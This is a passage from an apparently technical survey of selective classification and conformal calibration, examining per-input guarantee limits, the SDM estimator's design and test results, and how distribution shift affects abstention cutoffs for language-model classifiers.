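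The one-half requirement is essential. *Universal Verification* stated the result for thresholds above $1/K$, a condition that is equivalent for two classes but too weak for three. Suppose the thresholds for classes A, B and C are all between 0.4 and 0.45. The model gives 96% of class A inputs the probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and gives the remaining 4% the probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The first group gets the set {A, B}, which the system rejects, and the second gets {B}, which it accepts. Coverage within class A is 96%, but every accepted answer for that class is wrong. Schmaltz's later paper on activations uses one half.

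If all thresholds are above one half, the model's most probable class is already right for at least $1-\alpha$ of the inputs in every class, so a model that satisfies this condition on all its inputs meets the accuracy target for each class without abstaining. Schmaltz expects the condition to be rare on complete real-world datasets, so looks for a more familiar part of the data in which it approximately holds. Using the calibration labels to search for such a part gives up the exact guarantee, because the search favors parts where the thresholds happen to be high.

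### Why no guarantee can cover every individual input

People who rely on a single answer want to know how likely it is to be right. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, distinguishes guarantees that hold for a given calibration set, label or input, or for a combination of these. Exact validity for each given input usually can't be achieved. Schmaltz cites Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2020) for similar limits on what is possible without assumptions about the distribution.

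Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a strong impossibility result. It applies to every continuous distribution of inputs, including simple ones, where no exact value is likely to occur twice. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at every input, for every possible distribution. Then, at every input, its prediction set must contain each label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however implausible that label is. With two labels and $\alpha=0.05$, the set contains both at least 90% of the time. This is hardly better than ignoring the data and returning all labels 95% of the time and none otherwise.

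The proof adds a tiny exception to the distribution. Suppose a second world differs from ours only in that one text in a billion is an exact copy of a particular review $x$ with label $y$. A calibration set of 1,000 reviews will almost certainly contain no such copy, so it looks the same in both worlds. The method has to include $y$ in the second world, where $y$ is the correct label for $x$. Since the calibration data is the same, it has to include $y$ in ours too.

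For an abstaining classifier, the same argument has a blunter consequence. Suppose the system promises that, whenever it answers, its answer is right with probability at least $\beta$ for that very input. Let $A$ be the probability that it answers on $x$, and $A_c$ the probability that it answers with class $c$. In the world where copies of $x$ have label $c$, the promise requires $A_c\ge\beta A$. The calibration data look the same whichever class $c$ is, so this has to hold for all $K$ classes at once. Adding up the inequalities gives

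$$A\ \ge\ K\beta A,$$

which is possible for $\beta>1/K$ only if $A=0$. The only system that can keep the promise without further assumptions is one that always abstains.

Guarantees for large groups are easier. A developer can choose a limited number of groups in advance, such as short and long reviews, and compute a conformal cutoff for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives the promised coverage within every group. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) gives a general definition, which requires coverage within every event of positive probability. This requirement cannot be met literally, because the cases in which the prediction set misses the true label are themselves such an event.

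A developer who does not want to name the groups can require higher coverage over all inputs. Coverage of 99.5% overall implies coverage of at least 95% within any group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, because even if all the errors fell in that group, they would affect only 5% of it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for numerical predictions, no method with such a guarantee can do much better than this crude approach when the model describes the data well.

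Index-conditional calibration also covers only two groups per class, and accuracy can still vary widely within a group. If horror comedies make up 5% of the accepted positive reviews, a model that is right on 40% of them and 98% of the others is still 95% accurate on accepted positive reviews.

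## The similarity-distance-magnitude estimator and its tests

The similarity-distance-magnitude (SDM) estimator is Schmaltz's attempt to achieve index-conditional calibration on real data. For each input, it computes how many of the nearest training examples support the model's answer, how far away the nearest one is, and how clearly the model prefers that answer. It combines these into one figure, and the system answers only if that figure reaches a cutoff set from labelled calibration data. An early form of the method appeared in 2024 in *Reexpress*, a data analysis program for people who do not write code. This section describes the version Schmaltz published in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

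### Similarity and distance

The language model first processes a film review and a question about whether the review is positive. Schmaltz concatenates the final-layer features of the last token with their average over all tokens, which gives 6,144 numbers for Phi-3.5 and 8,192 for Mixtral. The language model's weights stay fixed. A small trainable network, the adaptor, compresses these numbers into 1,000 features and uses them to compute one logit (a score before conversion to probabilities) per class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction $\hat y$.

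To compute the similarity $q$, the system sorts the training reviews by their distance from the new text in the 1,000 features. Starting with the nearest, it counts the reviews that the adaptor labelled correctly and whose label matches the prediction for the new text. It stops at the first review that fails either condition. If the nearest 50 reviews pass and the next one fails, $q$ is 50, even if the thousand after that pass.

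In the earlier example with eight reviews and two features, suppose the model labels all eight correctly and classifies texts A and C as positive. Text A, at the mean of the positive class, has $q=4$. Text B, halfway between the classes, has $q \le 1$. Text C, far from all the reviews, has $q=2$ because its two nearest reviews are both positive. C therefore scores higher than B on similarity, so the method needs a separate measure of distance.

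Let $u$ be the distance from the new text to the nearest training review, and $u_i$ the same distance for calibration review $i$. The distance quantile is

$$d=\min_c\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i=c,\ u_i>u\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i=c\}},$$

where both counts leave out calibration reviews with $q=0$. This is nearly a conformal p-value for each class, without the added 1. The system takes the smallest value because it does not know the true class. If the text is farther from the training data than 60% of the positive calibration reviews and 50% of the negative ones, $d$ is 0.4. If it is farther away than every calibration review of either class, $d$ is 0. Both $q$ and $d$ are high for familiar inputs.

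Taking the minimum can give $d=0$ to ordinary members of a class when another class is much more compact. Suppose all negative calibration reviews lie within a distance of 1 from the training data, while positive ones lie as far away as 3. A positive review at a distance of 1.5 then gets $d=0$, although it may be ordinary for its class. Adding classes can only make this problem worse.

### The activation

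A classifier usually turns logits $z_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum. The SDM activation replaces $e$ with $2+q$ and multiplies each logit by $d$:

$$p_c=\frac{(2+q)^{d z_c}}{\sum_k (2+q)^{d z_k}} .$$

This equals a softmax whose logits have first been multiplied by $d\ln(2+q)$. The distance quantile $d$ therefore has a much stronger effect than the similarity $q$. Halving $d$ halves the multiplier, while raising $q$ from 50 to 100 increases it by only 17%. As long as $d$ is above 0, the class with the highest logit remains the most probable, so the activation changes only the confidence in the answer.

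The estimator also computes a rescaled similarity,

$$q'=\min\big(q,\ (2+q)^{p_{\hat y}}\big),$$

which it later compares with a minimum. For two classes with logits 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.881. The SDM activation gives:

| $q$ | $d$ | Output for the first class | $q'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.981 | 48.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 97.5 |
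| 100 | 0.1 | 0.716 | 27.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.500 | 10.1 |

When $d=0$ the output is uniform, however many neighbors agree and however large the logits are.

Schmaltz trains the adaptor with the same activation, except that the first pass through the training data uses ordinary softmax. After each pass, the system recomputes $q$ and $d$ for every training review, ignoring the review's match with itself. The loss is the negative logarithm, to base $2+q$, of the output for the true class. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_c$ is $d\,(p_c-1)$ for the true class and $d\,p_c$ for any other. A training review with $d$ near 0 therefore has almost no influence on the adaptor, even if the adaptor gets it badly wrong.

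Schmaltz trains the model in ten runs, each with new starting weights and a new random split of the 18,000 reviews into training and calibration data. Each run lasts 200 passes, and Schmaltz keeps the model from the pass with the lowest loss on the calibration data, averaged so that both classes count equally. The final model comes from the run with the lowest calibration loss.

### The search for a reliable region

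The single-label argument for accuracy within each true class requires every class threshold to be above one half. Schmaltz searches for a region of the calibration data where the thresholds reach the target accuracy itself, here 0.95:

1. Sort the calibration reviews by $q'$, leaving out those with $q'=0$.
2. Take the smallest $q'$ as a candidate minimum and keep all reviews with at least that value.
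3. For each true class $c$, set $\psi_c$ to the 5% quantile of the outputs $p_c$ among the kept reviews of that class.
4. If every $\psi_c$ is at least 0.95, stop and call the candidate $q'_{\min}$. Otherwise, move to the next larger $q'$ and repeat from step 3 with the reviews that remain.

If no candidate passes, $q'_{\min}$ is infinite and the system rejects everything. Otherwise, it accepts a new text if

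$$q'\ge q'_{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\hat y}\ge\psi_{\hat y}.$$

For film reviews with Phi-3.5, Schmaltz found a $q'_{\min}$ of 52.2. In the worked example, the text with $q=50$ and $d=0.5$ has a $q'$ of 48.3, which is below this minimum, so the system abstains despite an output of 0.981. The text with $q=100$ and the same $d$ passes this first test. Its output of 0.990 must still reach the threshold for its class, which is at least 0.95 and may be higher than 0.990.

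The minimum on $q'$ is almost a minimum on $q$. Since $q'$ cannot exceed $q$, an accepted review needs at least 53 matching neighbors in a row. Its output is also at least 0.95, and at that output 63 matches are always enough. A class with fewer than 53 training examples could never have an accepted prediction at this setting.

Long runs are sensitive to errors in the training data. If each neighbor independently had a 1% chance of being mislabelled or misclassified, a run of 53 would occur 59% of the time, and with a 5% chance, 7% of the time. Errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, so the effect is probably smaller for typical reviews. But one bad label deep inside a class can still reduce $q$ for many nearby inputs.

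Schmaltz has since added a procedure for several targets. It first searches for a region at a high target such as 0.99, removes the calibration examples in that region, then searches the rest at 0.98, and so on. A new text gets the highest target whose region includes it. This ranks texts outside the strictest region, though later searches have fewer calibration examples.

### The 2025 version

The estimator in *Universal Verification* had more steps. Schmaltz converted each SDM output to its quantile $v_c$ among the outputs of calibration examples of the same class, then rescaled the similarity to $\tilde q=v_{\hat y}\ln(2+q)$. Another linear layer, fitted on the calibration data, converted the quantiles into new probabilities. The stopping rule also differed, choosing the pass and run with the highest median $q$ on calibration data instead of the lowest loss.

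Two corrections allowed for uncertainty. One used the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the quantiles of a sample can be from those of the population. With $\hat n$ comparable calibration examples and a 95% target, the margin is

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\hat n}},$$

or 0.14 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 1,000. The estimator lowered the quantile of the predicted class by $\epsilon$ and raised the others by their own margins. It counted as comparable the calibration examples of the same class whose $\tilde q$ was no higher than that of the new input, so less familiar inputs got wider margins. This is an assumption about which examples are comparable, not a consequence of the inequality.

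The other correction accounted for differences between the ten runs. Schmaltz computed the median absolute deviation of the ten minimums and treated them as draws from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. He then raised the final minimum to the distribution's 95th percentile, which adds 6.3 times the deviation. The addition was negligible on film reviews, but on a fact-checking task it raised the minimum from about 1.8 to 2.4. A similar offset lowered the output probabilities.

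The 2026 version drops the extra layer and the Cauchy offsets. A sample-size margin remains in an appendix, now subtracted from $d$. Schmaltz recommends this margin for applications but does not use it in the experiments. With 1,000 comparable examples, the margin would lower the output for the text with $q=100$ from 0.990 to 0.986. In the appendix, Schmaltz also suggests accepting a text only if all ten models agree on the label and each would accept it.

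### Results at a 95% target

Schmaltz tested the estimator on the 1,583 film reviews and 4,750 social media posts, and on a fact-checking task. The training set for fact-checking has 6,000 true and false sentences built from templates and a knowledge base. The test set has 245 sentences that a language model wrote and people labelled. Classifiers do worse on the test sentences, but a user might not notice the shift because they look as simple as the training sentences.

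Most of the competing methods use a plain adaptor of the same size, trained with softmax. One accepts an answer when its class probability is at least 0.95. Another divides all logits by a single number fitted on the calibration data (temperature scaling) before applying the same cutoff. A third computes adaptive prediction sets and accepts inputs whose set contains exactly one label. The Bayesian last-layer method uses a separate small network of similar size and averages over many plausible settings of its final weights. Each table cell shows accuracy among accepted inputs, with the acceptance rate in brackets.

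| Method | Phi-3.5, reviews | Phi-3.5, posts | Phi-3.5, statements | Mixtral, reviews | Mixtral, posts | Mixtral, statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's own probability | 93% (98%) | 78% (96%) | 84% (97%) | 93% (100%) | 68% (99%) | 73% (100%) |
| Plain adaptor | 99% (84%) | 85% (9%) | 87% (41%) | 99% (87%) | 87% (10%) | 89% (42%) |
| Temperature scaling | 99% (83%) | 87% (7%) | 88% (36%) | 99% (84%) | 91% (6%) | 91% (39%) |
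| Adaptive prediction sets | 98% (90%) | 68% (32%) | 79% (52%) | 99% (91%) | 77% (32%) | 83% (59%) |
| Bayesian last layer | 99% (82%) | 94% (7%) | 88% (38%) | 99% (87%) | 96% (12%) | 94% (35%) |
| SDM estimator | 99% (68%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (12%) | 99% (74%) | 95% (2%) | None accepted |

On shifted inputs, the other methods mostly missed the target, and their results within some classes were worse than their overall figures. Among the negative posts that the plain Phi-3.5 adaptor accepted, it labelled only 57% correctly. The Bayesian last layer on Mixtral reached 96% overall, but only 79% of its accepted "negative" answers were right. The SDM estimator avoided such failures by abstaining on nearly every input.

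The estimator rejects many correct answers. Without any rejection, the Phi-3.5 adaptor trained with the SDM activation labelled 88% of posts correctly, or about 4,180 posts. The estimator accepted at most 71 of these. It also rejected 32% of the familiar reviews, although the same adaptor was about 96% accurate for each true class and each predicted class. These rejections protect against a shift that may never happen, and a developer who expected only film reviews could have met the 95% standard by answering everything.

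When the words of each review were shuffled, the estimator accepted fewer than 1% of the reviews with Phi-3.5 and none with Mixtral. The plain Phi-3.5 adaptor did better here, accepting 25% of them with at least 97% accuracy within each true class and each predicted class. The conclusion that other methods do poorly on such texts therefore holds in general but not in every case.

The methods also answer very different shares of the inputs, so their accuracies are hard to compare. A stricter cutoff would probably have raised the plain adaptor's accuracy on posts as well. A fairer test would compare accuracy at the same acceptance rate, or average it over all rates as Heng and Soh did.

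### Which part does the work

Schmaltz also applied simpler rules to the SDM-trained adaptors. The following table adds one component at a time, in the same format as above.

| Rule | Phi-3.5, reviews | Phi-3.5, posts | Mixtral, reviews | Mixtral, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 96% (100%) | 88% (100%) | 96% (100%) | 77% (100%) |
| Softmax output of at least 0.95 | 97% (96%) | 91% (87%) | 97% (98%) | 80% (91%) |
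| The same, with logits multiplied by $d$ | 99% (54%) | 100% (under 1%) | 99% (77%) | 98% (2%) |
| SDM output of at least 0.95 | 99% (81%) | 99% (2%) | 98% (90%) | 97% (8%) |
| Full estimator | 99% (68%) | 100% (1%) | 99% (74%) | 95% (2%) |

The distance quantile accounts for nearly all the rejected posts. Adding the similarity mainly recovers familiar reviews that distance alone would have rejected. The search for $q'_{\min}$ contributes little on this task. With Mixtral, a simple cutoff of 0.95 on the SDM output accepted about four times as many posts as the full estimator and met the target in all four groups. The full estimator narrowly missed the target in at least one group.

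The search is more useful on the statements. With Mixtral, the simple cutoff accepted 27% of them at 93% accuracy, but accuracy on false statements was only 88%. The full search rejected all the statements.

Since the estimator's rejections depend mostly on distance, the most informative comparison would be with another distance score, but the experiments do not include one. A developer could combine the plain adaptor's probability with a quantile cutoff on the nearest-neighbor distance of Sun and colleagues, and this much simpler system might reject the posts equally well.

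The SDM activation also changed accuracy before any rejection. Compared with the plain adaptor, it raised Phi-3.5's accuracy from 59% to 88% on posts and from 62% to 79% on statements. Mixtral gained seven percentage points on posts and five on statements. But on shuffled reviews, Phi-3.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 66%. Each figure comes from one final model, so it is unclear how much these differences depend on the random seed.

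### The fact-checking task

With Phi-3.5, the estimator accepted 12% of the statements, all of them true, and classified them all correctly. It abstained on every false statement. It meets index-conditional calibration on this sample, but a fact checker that never identifies a false statement has limited use.

With Mixtral, the search found no region at a target of 0.95, so no calibration statements were accepted. At a target of 0.94, it found a region with a $q'_{\min}$ of 134, which accepted 46% of them.

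The region at 0.94 had an accuracy of at least 96% on the calibration data within each true class and for each answer, so it would have met a 95% accuracy standard. The search failed at 0.95 because it also requires 95% of each class in the region to have an output of at least 0.95 for the true label. Schmaltz treats an infinite $q'_{\min}$ as a sign that the model is too weak or the data insufficient, but it can also mean that the answers are mostly right and their outputs are slightly too low.

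The stricter rule arguably helped here. On the test statements, the region at 0.94 was 96% accurate overall, but only 80% of its "false" answers were right.

### How few inputs lie behind the figures

The rounded shares and accuracies are enough to estimate the number of accepted inputs. For example, an accuracy of 0.9487 on accepted negative posts, which were about 1% of the test set, corresponds to 37 correct answers out of 39. The last column gives the lowest accuracy plausible at 95% confidence, using the same binomial bound as before.

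| Accepted group | Inputs | Errors | Accuracy could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, posts labelled negative | At most 47 | 0 | 94% or less |
| Mixtral, posts labelled negative | 39 | 2 | 85% |
| Phi-3.5, statements labelled true | 29 or 30 | 0 | 90% |
| Mixtral at 0.94, statements labelled false | 10 | 2 | 49% |

None of these groups is large enough to show that accuracy reaches its target. Even with no errors, showing 95% accuracy would take at least 59 inputs. The small groups also weaken the evidence against the method. If the true accuracy of Mixtral's "false" answers were 94%, a sample of ten would still contain two or more errors about 12% of the time.

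The experiments on posts and statements show convincingly that the estimator abstains under these shifts, but they provide much less evidence on whether the few answers it gives are reliable. Testing that would require a much larger shifted test set, or a milder shift that leaves more inputs in the accepted region.

An experiment in the 2025 paper comes closer. Schmaltz applied the earlier version to GPT-4o, a commercial model whose internal features outsiders cannot access. The adaptor received only seven numbers. Three were average token probabilities from parts of GPT-4o's response. The other four were positions for the answer letters, with the model's stated confidence placed at the letter it chose. Training and calibration used 102,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The shifted test set was a four-choice subset of the harder MMLU-Pro.

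| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers everything | 83.2% (100%) | 64.8% (100%) |
| Probability of the answer letter at least 0.95 | 92.1% (74%) | 87.0% (51%) |
| Stated confidence at least 0.95 | 95.3% (35%) | 85.7% (16%) |
| SDM estimator, 2025 version | 95.7% (38%) | 95.8% (22%) |

The accepted MMLU-Pro set contains about 1,190 questions, so its accuracy of 95.8% is uncertain by only about one percentage point. This is the best evidence that SDM can meet its target under a distribution shift while still answering a useful share of inputs. But Schmaltz reports only overall accuracy here, not accuracy for each answer letter, and no one has published the same test of the estimator's 2026 version.

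Schmaltz also looked at the five accepted computer science questions on which GPT-4o's answer differed from the official one. Schmaltz judged that the official answer was wrong in four cases and that the fifth question was arguably ambiguous. Some of the remaining errors on MMLU-Pro may therefore be labelling mistakes too.

The 2025 version used a different language model, with 1.2 billion parameters, and accepted none of the 4,750 posts. As a research comparison, Schmaltz also made a moderate change to one correction, using the upper end of the sample-size margin instead of the lower end. The estimator then accepted 35% of the posts. It labelled every accepted post positive and was right only 82% of the time.

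### Where the guarantee breaks down

The conformal argument requires the developer to fix the score without looking at the calibration data. Schmaltz uses that data to decide when to stop training, choose which of ten models to keep, and set the distance quantiles, $q'_{\min}$ and the class thresholds. The search makes this worse because it can try thousands of candidate minimums and stops at the first one that passes. The exact guarantee of accuracy within each true class therefore does not apply to the finished system.

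On familiar data, this reuse seems to do little harm. With Phi-3.5, the estimator accepted 69% of the calibration reviews and 68% of the test reviews, at 99% accuracy on both. With Mixtral, it accepted 74% of both. The calibration set is large, and training uses it only to choose among candidates, not to fit the adaptor's weights. Reusing a small calibration set would be riskier.

To fix this, a developer could complete the training and the search, then set the class thresholds again on new labelled examples from the same source. The usual conformal coverage guarantee would then hold for those thresholds within the region. If all the thresholds were still above one half, the guarantee would also apply to accuracy within each true class, by the single-label argument.

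The other half of index-conditional calibration, accuracy for each predicted class, has no comparable proof. Accepted answers have an SDM output of at least 0.95, and the method treats this output as the probability that the answer is right, but the formula does not ensure that the two match. The base $2+q$ and the multiplier $d$ are sensible design choices, and Schmaltz describes this half of the standard as empirically motivated.

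The main experiments only weakly test accuracy within each predicted class. Their two classes were about equally common, so high accuracy within each true class already implied high accuracy within each predicted class. This doesn't hold when one class is rare. Schmaltz assumes roughly balanced classes in the training data, so a developer with a rare class should check accuracy within each predicted class separately.

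Like other scores that depend on features, SDM also fails when an unfamiliar class has the same features as a known one, as with the dogs among the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. The neighbors of an input from the unfamiliar class are then close, correctly labelled and in agreement, so all three components support the wrong answer.

### Costs and updates

The system must store the features of all training examples and compare each new input with them. At 1,000 features per example, 9,000 reviews take up about 36 megabytes and a million examples about 4 gigabytes. Schmaltz reasonably compares the extra computation per input to the document searches that many language model systems already perform.

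Training takes more computation because the system must find the neighbors of every training example after every pass. For 9,000 examples, an exact search computes about 81 million distances per pass, or 160 billion over ten runs of 200 passes. For a million examples, it would compute a trillion per pass. In a further experiment, matching on the language model's original features instead of the adaptor's also kept the estimator calibrated, but it made each comparison slower and reduced acceptance on most datasets.

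In return, a developer can inspect the training examples behind an answer and add new ones without retraining. New examples change $q$ and $d$ but not the predicted label. Schmaltz suggests also adding examples of classes that the model cannot predict. Their labels never match the prediction, so any such neighbor ends the count of matches and lowers $q$. This would make use of sample outliers with little extra computation, though Schmaltz has not compared it with training on an explicit "other" class. After a large update, a developer would have to repeat the search for $q'_{\min}$, because the old value was found with the old set of neighbors.

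### Independent evidence

Schmaltz is the only author of both papers and works for Reexpress AI, which makes the software in which the method first appeared. On a personal website, Schmaltz describes the focus of that work as scaling SDM methods. The code is public, but no independent replication appears to have been published. The most useful first step for other researchers would be to compare the estimator with a plain distance cutoff, on a shift mild enough for the estimator to accept several hundred inputs in each class.

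## How distribution shift breaks cutoffs and calibration

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. Without exchangeability, a fixed cutoff can fail in two ways. The scores of harmless inputs may rise, so the system rejects far more of them than intended. Or the system may accept about as many inputs as before but be wrong on more of them, because the accepted inputs are now of a different kind. A developer can detect a rise in rejections without labels, but not a fall in accuracy.

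### When harmless inputs cross the cutoff

Suppose the scores of familiar film reviews follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a cutoff of 1.645 rejects 5% of them. The review site then raises its length limit. Longer reviews get higher scores, although the model labels them just as well. If every score rises by $\delta$, the share of reviews that the system rejects becomes

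$$1-\Phi(1.645-\delta),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. For a 1% target, 2.326 takes the place of 1.645.

| Change in every score, in standard deviations | Rejected, 5% target | Rejected, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 26% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |

A rise of one standard deviation multiplies false alarms by five at the 5% target and by nine at the 1% target. A stricter target therefore gives fewer false alarms in total, but their rate is less stable.

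When a model uses many features, small changes in each can raise the average distance by one standard deviation. With 512 Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance has an average of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. If every feature lies 3% farther from its class mean than before, too little for any single feature to look unusual, the average rises by 6%, or about one standard deviation. The system then rejects roughly 27% of familiar inputs instead of 5%.

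A general limit on this damage comes from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of inputs. The rejected inputs are one such set, so with calibration distribution $P$ and test distribution $Q$,

$$\big|Q(s(X)>t)-P(s(X)>t)\big|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

For two Gaussians one standard deviation apart, the total variation distance is 0.38, so the rejection rate can rise by at most 38 percentage points at any cutoff. At the 5% cutoff, it rises by 21 points. The bound needs no assumption about the score, but it is only useful for small shifts. A simple classifier could tell reviews from social media posts almost perfectly, so their total variation distance is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any increase in the rejection rate.

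### When the mix of accepted inputs changes

Suppose the accepted reviews are either plain or ironic, and the model is right on 99% of the plain ones and 70% of the ironic ones. If 90% of accepted reviews are plain, selective accuracy is $0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.70$, or 96%. If the two kinds become equally common, selective accuracy falls to 85%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind is unchanged and every review may still score below the cutoff.

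More generally, divide the accepted inputs into cells. Let $w_j$ be the share of accepted inputs in cell $j$ and $a_j$ the model's accuracy there, and let $w'_j$ and $a'_j$ be the same quantities after the shift. The change in selective accuracy is

$$A'-A=\sum_j (w'_j-w_j)\,a_j+\sum_j w'_j\,(a'_j-a_j).$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of the new mix, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changes in accuracy within cells. In the example, only the mix changed. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every $a_j$ leaves the left-hand sum unchanged. It follows that

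$$\Big|\sum_j (w'_j-w_j)\,a_j\Big|\le (a_{\max}-a_{\min})\cdot\frac12\sum_j|w'_j-w_j| .$$

The last factor is the total variation distance between the two mixes. Here it is 0.4 and the accuracies differ by 0.29, so the bound is 0.116. The fall from 0.961 to 0.845 equals this bound, as it always does with two cells.

The distance in this bound is measured over accepted inputs only, and it can be much larger than the distance over all inputs. If the system accepts a share $r$ of inputs before the shift and $r'$ after it, the distance among accepted inputs can be as large as $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)/\max(r,r')$. Suppose a system answers only 5% of inputs, and nine tenths of those are plain reviews. If 2% of all inputs change from accepted plain reviews to accepted ironic ones, the two kinds become equally common among accepted inputs, which is enough to cause the whole drop from 96% to 85%. Answering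 rarely therefore doesn't protect the system against a change in the inputs it accepts.

If a developer knew how much more or less likely each input had become, they could reweight the calibration errors to match. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends this approach to a wider class of losses. Reweighting corrects for a change in the mix of inputs, but not for a change in the model's accuracy on a given kind of input.

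### What each kind of shift does to index-conditional calibration

Different shifts threaten different halves of index-conditional calibration.

| What changes | Accuracy within each true class | Accuracy within each predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies (label shift) | Stays the same | Can collapse for a class that becomes rare |
| Inputs (covariate shift) | Can collapse for a class that becomes rare | Can fall, unless the model meets the target on every accepted input |
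| Labels of the same inputs (concept shift) | Can fall | Can fall |
| A new class appears | Stays the same for the old classes, zero for the new one | Falls for every label that the model gives to the new inputs |

Label shift leaves accuracy within each true class unchanged, but accuracy within a predicted class also depends on how common each class is. If class 0 makes up a share $\pi$ of accepted inputs and the accuracies within the two true classes are $a_0$ and $a_1$, Bayes' rule gives

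$$P(Y=0\mid \hat y=0,\ \text{accepted})=\frac{\pi a_0}{\pi a_0+(1-\pi)(1-a_1)} .$$

Suppose the model correctly labels 95% of the accepted inputs in each class. If the two classes are equally common, 95% of its "0" answers are right. If class 0 falls to 1% of accepted inputs, then out of 10,000, the model correctly labels 95 of the 100 inputs in class 0 but also labels 495 of the 9,900 inputs in class 1 as "0". Only 95 of its 590 "0" answers are right, or 16%. To bring this back to 95%, the model could mislabel only five of the 9,900 inputs in class 1, which would require 99.95% accuracy on that class.

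Scores that measure how unfamiliar an input is give little warning of label shift, a change in how often each class occurs. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose one option from a list. They changed the class frequencies in a set of news articles to create class imbalances of 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. Detectors based on the model's confidence or on the texts' position in feature space missed most of these shifts. A test that compared how often the model predicted each label, in windows of 50 texts, detected 95% to 99% of them.

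Covariate shift can do the reverse, changing accuracy within each true class while leaving accuracy within each predicted class the same. Suppose the system accepts two groups of texts, labels one "negative" and the other "positive", and has a 96% chance of being right on every text. Accuracy within each predicted class is then 96% whatever the groups' sizes. If the groups are equally large, accuracy within each true class is also 96%. But if the "negative" group shrinks to 100 out of 10,000 texts, about 96 of those are truly negative, and so are about 396 of the 9,900 texts labelled "positive". The model is then right on only about 20% of truly negative texts.

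This is the favorable case for covariate shift. Real models are more accurate on some accepted inputs than on others, so a change in the mix of inputs can lower both kinds of accuracy, as the ironic reviews do.

Concept shift changes the correct labels but not the inputs, so the scores, rejection rate and predicted labels stay the same. Suppose the meaning of a slang word reverses, which flips the correct label of 10% of accepted texts. A model that was right on 95% of both the affected and unaffected texts is now right on $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05$, or 86%, of accepted texts. Detecting this drop requires new labels or outside knowledge.

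The model misclassifies every input from a new class, so accepting even a small share of these inputs can push accuracy below the target. If accuracy on accepted inputs from the old classes is 97%, overall accuracy falls below a 95% target once new-class inputs make up more than about 2.1% of those accepted.

### Can the accepted region withstand unfamiliar inputs?

Schmaltz claims that, all else being equal, the share of inputs with similarity $q=0$ or distance quantile $d=0$ can be arbitrarily larger in use than in training without affecting the calibration of the SDM estimator's accepted region. Schmaltz also describes this region as relatively robust to label shift because each class has its own threshold, but acknowledges that no method can stay calibrated under every possible shift.

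A short proof supports the central claim. Let $R$ be the accepted region, and suppose that a share $\lambda$ of new inputs comes from a source $U$ that never produces an input in $R$, while the rest follow the old distribution $P$. For any part $B$ of the region,

$$\frac{Q(B)}{Q(R)}=\frac{(1-\lambda)P(B)}{(1-\lambda)P(R)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(R)} .$$

The mix of accepted inputs is therefore the same for every $\lambda$ below 1. If the labels of these inputs also follow the same pattern as before, accuracy on them stays the same too. Whether this helps in practice depends on whether the premises hold.

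By construction, the system rejects every input with $q=0$ or $d=0$, but unfamiliar inputs may not have these values. With Mixtral, the estimator accepted 74% of the reviews and about 2% of the social media posts. It was right on 99% of the accepted reviews and 95% of the accepted posts. If its answers on those posts had instead been no better than guesses, accuracy on accepted inputs would drop below 95% once posts made up more than 77% of all inputs. That is impressive resistance, but it does not extend to an arbitrary share of posts. If the system accepted half of the posts, with all else equal, the limit would be 12%. The share it can withstand thus depends on a measured acceptance rate, which will differ for every new source. For a source like the dogs whose features lay among those of the cats, that rate could be close to 100%.

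"Ceteris paribus" is also a demanding condition, because the mix of familiar inputs inside the region must stay the same. The mix changed in Schmaltz's fact-checking test. With Phi-3.5, false statements made up about three fifths of the accepted calibration data but none of the accepted test data. The accepted answers were all correct, but the proof can't explain that result because it doesn't cover this kind of change.

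The region must also be calibrated initially, which the search does not guarantee because it reuses the calibration data. The claim about label shift is right for accuracy within each true class but wrong within each predicted class, as the 16% example shows, because setting a threshold for each class does not correct for a change in class frequencies.

The proof also applies to every fixed rule for accepting inputs, including a plain cutoff on the nearest-neighbor distance or the highest class probability, because it doesn't use similarity, distance or magnitude. Adding inputs that a system rejects never changes its accuracy on the inputs it accepts. SDM could still improve on other rules by accepting fewer unfamiliar inputs, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

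### Certified cutoffs for language models that choose from a list

Saeed and colleagues tested how well certified cutoffs hold under distribution shift. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on four tasks: news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and science questions. They then tested the models on nine shifted datasets, including bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents, tweets about finance, exam questions, news with altered class frequencies, and familiar questions with reordered or reworded options. They trained each model three times, giving 27 tests per model.

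The main score comes from a logistic regression that predicts the model's errors from signals such as its highest probability, the gap between its top two options and the number of options. Candidate cutoffs were tested from strictest to loosest, using a 90% confidence upper bound on the error rate.

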